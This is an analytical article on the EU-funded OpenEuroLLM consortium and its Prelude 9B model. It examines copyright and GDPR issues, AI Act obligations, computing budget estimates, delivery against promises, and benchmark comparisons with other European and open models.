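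It isn't clear which exception covers OpenEuroLLM. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) draws on eight interviews with people from seven European projects, including OpenEuroLLM. It reports that the consortium relies on Article 3. But five of the consortium's partners are companies, and its EU funding requires a model that firms can use commercially. The Polish project PLLUM chose Article 4 because it wanted to allow commercial use, although all its partners were research institutions. One unnamed interviewee described a project that follows Article 4 because the Digital Europe Programme requires commercially usable results. That programme funds OpenEuroLLM, so people within the consortium may disagree about its legal basis.

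The consortium tries to respect opt-outs whichever exception applies. It relies on robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Common Crawl follows these instructions. For some older HPLT data, the partners went back through the crawls and removed sites whose robots.txt refused access.

Filtering by robots.txt alone misses some opt-outs. If a newspaper forbids AI training only in its terms of use, the filter will keep its articles, though it's unclear whether such a notice is legally valid. A block on the newspaper's own site also won't remove copies of its articles on blogs. One interviewee said that filtering by written notices would take a significant part of a project's computing budget.

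Training on the data is legally easier than keeping and sharing it, where Drabczyk and Tarkowski found the greatest uncertainty for OpenEuroLLM. One interviewee had hoped that the right to keep copies for checking results would justify publishing them, but lawyers thought the clause too weak. The Apache licence doesn't solve this, since OpenEuroLLM can't license a newspaper's articles on the newspaper's behalf. The machine-translated text has the same problem, because the consortium translated it from a web crawl and a translation normally needs the original author's permission.

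Publishing more data makes the project easier to check but also exposes it to more copyright claims. Drabczyk and Tarkowski want EU law to give researchers a right to share training data, and to state clearly that publishing an open model is compatible with Article 3. Their proposals suggest that current law doesn't clearly protect what OpenEuroLLM is doing. COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for wider reuse of culture and knowledge, commissioned the study, and the interviews were with developers and data experts, not publishers. The study is therefore better evidence of how developers work than of how a court would rule.

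The project also doesn't vouch for the legal suitability of the collections in its catalogue of training data. That is sensible, since the people who compile a web crawl rarely own the pages in it. Oepen, Bañón and colleagues (2025), in *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*, described a first version with five collections, about 110 terabytes compressed, which every user of the LUMI supercomputer can read. To be listed, a collection had to be generally accessible, have clear terms of use and not restrict modification or use for training language models. For the final selection, the project promised to follow the copyright directive, data protection law and the AI Act.

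Other developers have avoided the problem by using less text. The French company Pleias trains only on openly licensed material, and the Dutch project GPT-NL on licensed and public domain material. OpenEuroLLM has no budget for licences or for its own crawling. In June 2026, after two years of talks, Slovenia's GAMS project reached an agreement with the country's national library that opened the library's digitised collection to language model developers. Similar agreements could give OpenEuroLLM the local text that web crawls lack, but it would need them in many countries. One interviewee thought the project "basically doomed for a long time" because it wouldn't get enough national data.

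### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Hajič told Meyer that the GDPR "could be a problem", and that the project was trying to get around it by pseudonymising the data, which he explained as deleting people's names. He acknowledged that the automatic process might miss some names.

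Even a small error rate leaves many names in a collection this large. If people's names appear a billion times in the text and the program finds 99% of them, 10 million remain.

Deleting names doesn't make text anonymous. If a village website reported that Jana Nováková, the only local vet, was recovering from a heart operation, her neighbours would recognise her without the name, and a stranger could find her name by searching for the rest of the sentence. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remain personal data for anyone who could reasonably use additional information to link them to a person. Only anonymous data fall outside the regulation, so the project still has duties under it even though pseudonymisation reduces the risk to people.

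The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data if it has a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that is not outweighed by the rights of the people concerned. Leftover names would therefore not automatically make Prelude unlawful, but the project would need such a ground for using them. Publication adds a difficulty, since the project can delete a person's details from its own copy but not from copies that others have downloaded.

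Hajič said the partners had dealt with most privacy issues while building HPLT's dataset, but HPLT 3.0 is only one of Prelude's nine sources, and the model's announcement doesn't mention whether the developers removed names from any of them. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but these were not yet law in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

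### High-risk uses

Hajič also argued that openness will be essential for high-risk uses of AI, which require a lot of reporting to the authorities. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and they apply to the finished system. A company that uses Prelude to build a program that ranks job applicants has to manage the program's risks, test its accuracy, keep records and provide for human oversight. OpenEuroLLM doesn't take on these duties by publishing the model.

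Published data and training records would help the company explain where its program came from. They are particularly useful because, under the open-source exemption, OpenEuroLLM doesn't have to supply such information. But the company would still need to test whether its program treats men and women equally, which it can't learn from the training text alone. Calling openness "essential" also goes too far, because providers of closed models must give documentation to the firms that build on them, and those firms can build high-risk systems too.

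No one will be able to judge this argument in practice for some time, because the July 2026 amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Some other duties on systems already apply. For instance, a company that releases a new chatbot based on Prelude must watermark the text the chatbot generates.

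### Safety and wider risks

In OpenEuroLLM's plans, safety mainly means testing and legal compliance. The project's goals in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* include more evaluation results in all official EU languages, "including AI safety and alignment with the AI Act". Alignment here means compliance with the law, though AI researchers more often use the word for getting a model to do what people intend.

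Prelude, as a base model, has had no safety training. OpenEuroLLM leaves safeguards to those who adapt the model and says the model isn't meant for high-stakes decisions. The announcement lists several tests of language and knowledge but none of safety. This seems acceptable for a research model of this size, since anyone can already download more capable ones. It would be harder to defend for a much stronger model, because a developer can't recall published parameters and users can train safeguards away.

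*Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) lists Hajič as one of the project's two spokespeople. His interviews about OpenEuroLLM with Fortune, TechCrunch and UK Forum covered law, languages, computing and money, but contained little about wider AI risks. When he called the project "high-stakes", he was referring to its public funding. He did not discuss criminal misuse or the possibility that people might lose control of very capable systems. These were short interviews about a project launch, so they are weak evidence of how seriously he takes such risks.

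## Can a public consortium build a competitive model?

OpenEuroLLM's early critics doubted that the consortium could build a good model on its budget, though few objected to open European models as such. TechCrunch reported several of their objections and Hajič's replies in February 2025, and Prelude 9B now provides some evidence on who was right.

### Twenty partners and one training run

Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of Pleias, doubted that more than 20 organisations could keep the focus of a small private firm. A small firm that picks the wrong design loses its own money, so it has good reason to notice quickly and change course, whereas no single partner in a consortium bears the loss. Hajič answered that academic expertise and the companies' focus could complement each other. Yasser Jadidi of Aleph Alpha, one of the partners, told Meyer that open-source projects often have many participants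 and aren't hindered by them.

Jadidi's comparison only partly fits. Thousands of programmers can work on one operating system because each contributes small changes that others can test and undo. A training run has one design and one mix of data, and somebody must settle both before weeks of computing begin. Collecting text and checking tests in each language are easier to divide. Prelude's in-depth evaluations cover German, Norwegian and Finnish, and the project has partners in Germany, Norway and Finland.

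A smaller group of partners may be doing most of the work. According to OpenEuroLLM, Hajič thanked "especially the core partners" when he reviewed the first year. That would make the consortium less unwieldy than its partner list suggests, but it would also partly support Stasenko's point.

In Switzerland, two universities and the national supercomputing centre led the work on Apertus, a fully open model with up to 70 billion parameters, released in September 2025, 15 months before Prelude. They had started earlier and had their own supercomputer. Still, public institutions can evidently build a large model, so the number of partners may matter more than who pays them.

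The best-known European developer, France's Mistral, is missing from the European Commission's list of participants. Hajič told TechCrunch that he had approached the company but that this hadn't led to a focused discussion about participating. Schön (2026), in *Evropa má nové velké jazykové modely*, called Mistral the only significant European success in AI so far, so the consortium lacks some of the most relevant experience on the continent. But Mistral sells its own models, so it had little reason to help publish complete instructions for building a competing one.

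### Overlap with other European projects

André Martins of Técnico, the University of Lisbon's engineering school, leads the EuroLLM project. He objected to OpenEuroLLM's similar name and to the duplicated effort, and hoped researchers wouldn't start from scratch whenever a new project got funding. EuroLLM had released a model with 9 billion parameters in December 2024, two months before OpenEuroLLM began. heise online pointed to another overlap, with the German-led project OpenGPT-X, many of whose participants also joined OpenEuroLLM. OpenGPT-X had published Teuken-7B, a model trained on all 24 official EU languages, in November 2024.

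Hajič called the similarity between the names OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM "unfortunate" and said that EU funding rules limited his project's work with partners outside the EU. This explains why the University of Edinburgh, a partner in both HPLT and EuroLLM, couldn't simply join, but not why EuroLLM's members inside the EU, such as Técnico, stayed separate. Sarlin had told TNW that OpenEuroLLM would be "one focused effort" instead of many small, fragmented projects.

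The two teams have since worked together to some extent. Hajič listed EuroLLM as an informal cooperation in June 2025, and the teams later built the synthetic dataset together. When EuroLLM launched its 22-billion-parameter model, the University of Edinburgh presented OpenEuroLLM as a fellow initiative.

Even so, Europe now has more such projects than it did in 2025. Spider's Web's *Europa chce własnego ChataGPT. Jedna kluczowa różnica* (2026) reported on EUROPA, a plan to build a model comparable to the world's best that would cover the 24 official EU languages. Funding two teams can be worthwhile if they try different methods and publish enough to learn from each other. But they compete for the same supercomputers, and OpenEuroLLM is short of computing time.

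### Is the budget too small?

The first $100 billion of Stargate, the American data-centre programme, is about 2,600 times the project's €37.4 million, which Meyer called "a pittance" by comparison. An equal split among 20 partners over three years would give each one about €620,000 a year, enough for seven or eight researchers at €80,000 each.

Stargate is a poor comparison because its data centres also run models for paying customers, while OpenEuroLLM only has to develop them. Sarlin replied that supercomputer time comes on top of the cash and might be worth more. The grants announced by December 2025 total at least 14.5 million GPU hours. They would match the €37.4 million at about €2.60 an hour, which seems high for older chips such as Leonardo's but reasonable for Jupiter's newer ones. So Sarlin was probably right about the order of magnitude.

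What matters more is how much training these hours can pay for. Leonardo's Nvidia A100 chips can each do about 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. They never reach this in practice, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. With an efficiency of 40%, a fairly good figure for a large run,

GPU hours = operations / (312 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600)

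| Training run | Operations | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Test model (2 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens) | 4.8 × 10^22 | 0.11 million |
| Prelude 9B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.2 million |
| 32-billion-parameter model, 10 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^24 | 4.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.3 million |
| Apertus 70B (15 trillion tokens) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 14 million |
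| A run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 223 million |

Prelude would have taken about seven weeks of continuous running on 1,024 chips. If efficiency was only 25%, it would have taken 1.9 million chip-hours, or eleven weeks.

The award of more than 10 million hours in December 2025 is therefore substantial. It would cover Prelude about eight times over, or a 32-billion-parameter model twice. It would also be enough for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model behind R1, which alarmed American developers in early 2025. The capacity is probably higher, because the newer chips in Jupiter or MareNostrum 5 can do up to three times as much work per hour as an A100. But the largest developers had probably passed 10^26 operations in a single run by 2025. A run of that size would take more than 20 times the award at A100 speeds.

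A project also can't use all its computing hours on one final run. Training eleven of the small test models takes about as much computing as training Prelude. Generating synthetic text, restarting failed runs and training a chat version take additional computing.

Hajič's statements fit these numbers. In March 2025 he told Charles University's magazine that he firmly hoped the partners' computing centres would provide enough capacity. When the large award came, he said in OpenEuroLLM's announcement that it would let the project continue "towards its stated goals". Three months later he was again asking for more computing for the final models. Sarlin's reply thus answers the claim that the project lacked the resources to train a useful model, but it doesn't show that the project has enough to train one that competes with the best.

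Developers can also get more out of each hour. Prelude is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of parameters and uses only a few for each token, so it can store more knowledge for the same amount of computing. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, describes Snowball, a fully open model of this kind from the Marin project, which a non-profit organisation funds. Snowball has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion at a time. Like Prelude, it trained on 10 trillion tokens:

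6 × 2 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^23 operations

This is less than a quarter of Prelude's total. Snowball's base version also beat Marin's earlier dense model, which had 32 billion parameters, on the tests Marin had chosen for that older model. But a user has to load all 67 billion of Snowball's parameters into memory, which takes about 134 gigabytes at two bytes each, while Prelude fits on one graphics card. Hajič wanted a small model that firms could run themselves, so a dense design makes sense for Prelude. It's a more questionable choice for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is also dense.

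European supercomputers can handle a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Simpson (2026) reports on training one on shared public machines in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*. Such training had seemed unfeasible because of bottlenecks in the connections between chips.

### Promises and delivery

| Promise | By early December 2026 |
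|---|---|
| An intermediate model, possibly within a year (February 2025) | Small reference models by March 2026 |
| First models by 31 July 2026 (project schedule) | Prelude 9B, about four months later |
| An 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" (March 2026) | Prelude, with 9 billion |
| A larger model to follow | A 32-billion-parameter model in its early stages |
| A version of Prelude that follows instructions | Due "in the next few weeks" |
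| Final models by January 2028 | Not yet due |

GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) dates the announcement of Prelude to 2 December. The project may have technically met the July deadline with its smaller models, but Prelude is the first model it calls official.

A four-month delay is modest for a research project with 20 partners, though it matters more in a field where models quickly become outdated. The schedule for the next model has less room for delay. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take almost six months on 1,024 A100 chips, so a run that began in December 2026 would end around the start of June 2027. That leaves about eight months before the grant ends for further training, testing and any larger final model. More chips would shorten the run but use up the same number of chip-hours.

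In its first year, OpenEuroLLM also helped the open research groups LAION, Ontocord and Open-Sci build MixtureVitae, a training dataset of text whose licences permit reuse. The project describes it as the first such dataset to match or beat strong datasets without that restriction, such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. This could ease the copyright problem considerably. But the listed sources for Prelude, the project's main model, include DCLM and not MixtureVitae.

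### How Prelude was trained and tested

Prelude was trained on 256 of Leonardo's nodes, each with four GPUs. Each training step processed about 8.4 million tokens and then updated the model's parameters, and the full run took roughly 1.2 million steps. OpenEuroLLM reports saving a copy of the model every 2,400 steps, or about 20 billion tokens, so a complete set would number around 500. Researchers can use these copies to find out, for instance, when the model learned Finnish case endings and whether it got worse at anything later.

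The size of the adjustments stayed constant until the annealing phase. This schedule suits a project that receives computing time in batches, because the developers can extend the constant phase without fixing the length of the run in advance. They first trained the model on stretches of 4,096 tokens and later extended its maximum input to 256,000. The five tests named in the announcement all use short texts, so they don't measure how well Prelude handles a long report.

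| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Belebele | Answer questions about a short passage |
| Global MMLU | Answer exam questions, many of them translated from English |
| INCLUDE | Answer questions from local exams |
| MultiBLiMP | Prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical wrong one |
| xHellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a short text |

A base model can take such tests without being able to hold a conversation. For a multiple-choice question, the test program usually calculates how probable the model finds each answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. Guessing among four answers would score 25%. MultiBLiMP compares whole sentences. A Czech pair might be *Dívka čte knihu* ("The girl reads a book") and *Dívka čtou knihu*, where the verb is wrongly plural. The model passes if

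P(Dívka čte knihu) > P(Dívka čtou knihu)

According to OpenEuroLLM, Prelude ranks consistently "among the strongest of the open models evaluated" on the multilingual tests. On English tests, after the developers had dealt with overlap between the questions and the training data, it was "broadly competitive with other fully open models at similar scale". The announcement doesn't give scores or name the other models, but the project publishes its scores separately with the evaluation code, so others can rerun the tests and add models.

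The consortium chose both the tests and the models it compared, which is normal for a release but makes a high ranking easier to achieve. The English claim covers only fully open models of about the same size, so it excludes open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma. "Broadly competitive" probably means that Prelude scores higher than some of the fully open models and lower than others. The multilingual claim is stronger and concerns the ability that matters most to Hajič's case.

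### Prelude beside other models

| Model | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | September 2025 | 8 and 70 billion |
| EuroLLM-22B | December 2025 | 22 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion |
| Marin Snowball | October 2026 | 67 billion (about 2 billion active) |
| Prelude 9B | December 2026 | 9 billion |

EuroLLM-22B is the most awkward comparison for OpenEuroLLM's Prelude because it came out a year earlier, is more than twice the size and already had a version that follows instructions. Prelude's advantage is how much its developers have published. According to the European Open Source AI Index, EuroLLM's technical report describes the datasets used in its main training, while OpenEuroLLM has released most of its training data, along with its training logs. These releases are more useful to a researcher than to a company that needs a working assistant.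 Finding out which model is better in, say, Slovak would require testing both on the same questions, since size and release date don't settle it.

When Prelude appeared, Europe already had a fully open multilingual model in Apertus, which had reached version 1.5 a year after its first release. This weakens the claim that OpenEuroLLM fills a gap. Prelude still adds a second, independent example, with its own tokenizer and a different mix of data.

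Mistral Large 4, which firms can also download, has about 110 times as many parameters as Prelude. The leading Chinese open-weight developers had reached roughly the same size by mid-2025, when Moonshot released Kimi K2. A user who wants help with a hard programming task has no reason to choose Prelude over any of these models. But at two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, far more than a small firm's equipment can handle. For sorting letters or drafting routine replies in one language, a small model with some further training may be good enough and much cheaper.

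### Hajič's two standards

At the launch, Hajič hoped for models that could compete with those available three years later, in early 2028. It is too early to judge Prelude by that standard, and the project describes it as "experimental" on its web page. But the project still has far to go. As of December 2026, it has a small base model, while others offer far larger systems that already work as assistants.

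Snowball gives a rough idea of what a well-run open project can expect. Feuer puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. If OpenEuroLLM's final models did equally well in January 2028, they would match the best open-weight models of their size from between October 2026 and April 2027, and would be further behind the best models of any size. OpenEuroLLM would need much more computing or a marked gain in efficiency to do better, so Hajič's hope looks unlikely to come true for general ability. It's more realistic for languages that large developers neglect, where careful work on data can make up for some of the difference in scale.

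Hajič's fallback was a model that was only "good" but had its components based in Europe. Prelude comes close to this, though its reliance on American chips and text makes it less than fully European. Its multilingual results seem good for its size, and a consortium that had no large model of its own in early 2025 has now trained and documented one. Few town halls or small companies could use a base model as it is, so whether Prelude is good enough for them depends on the instruction-following version.
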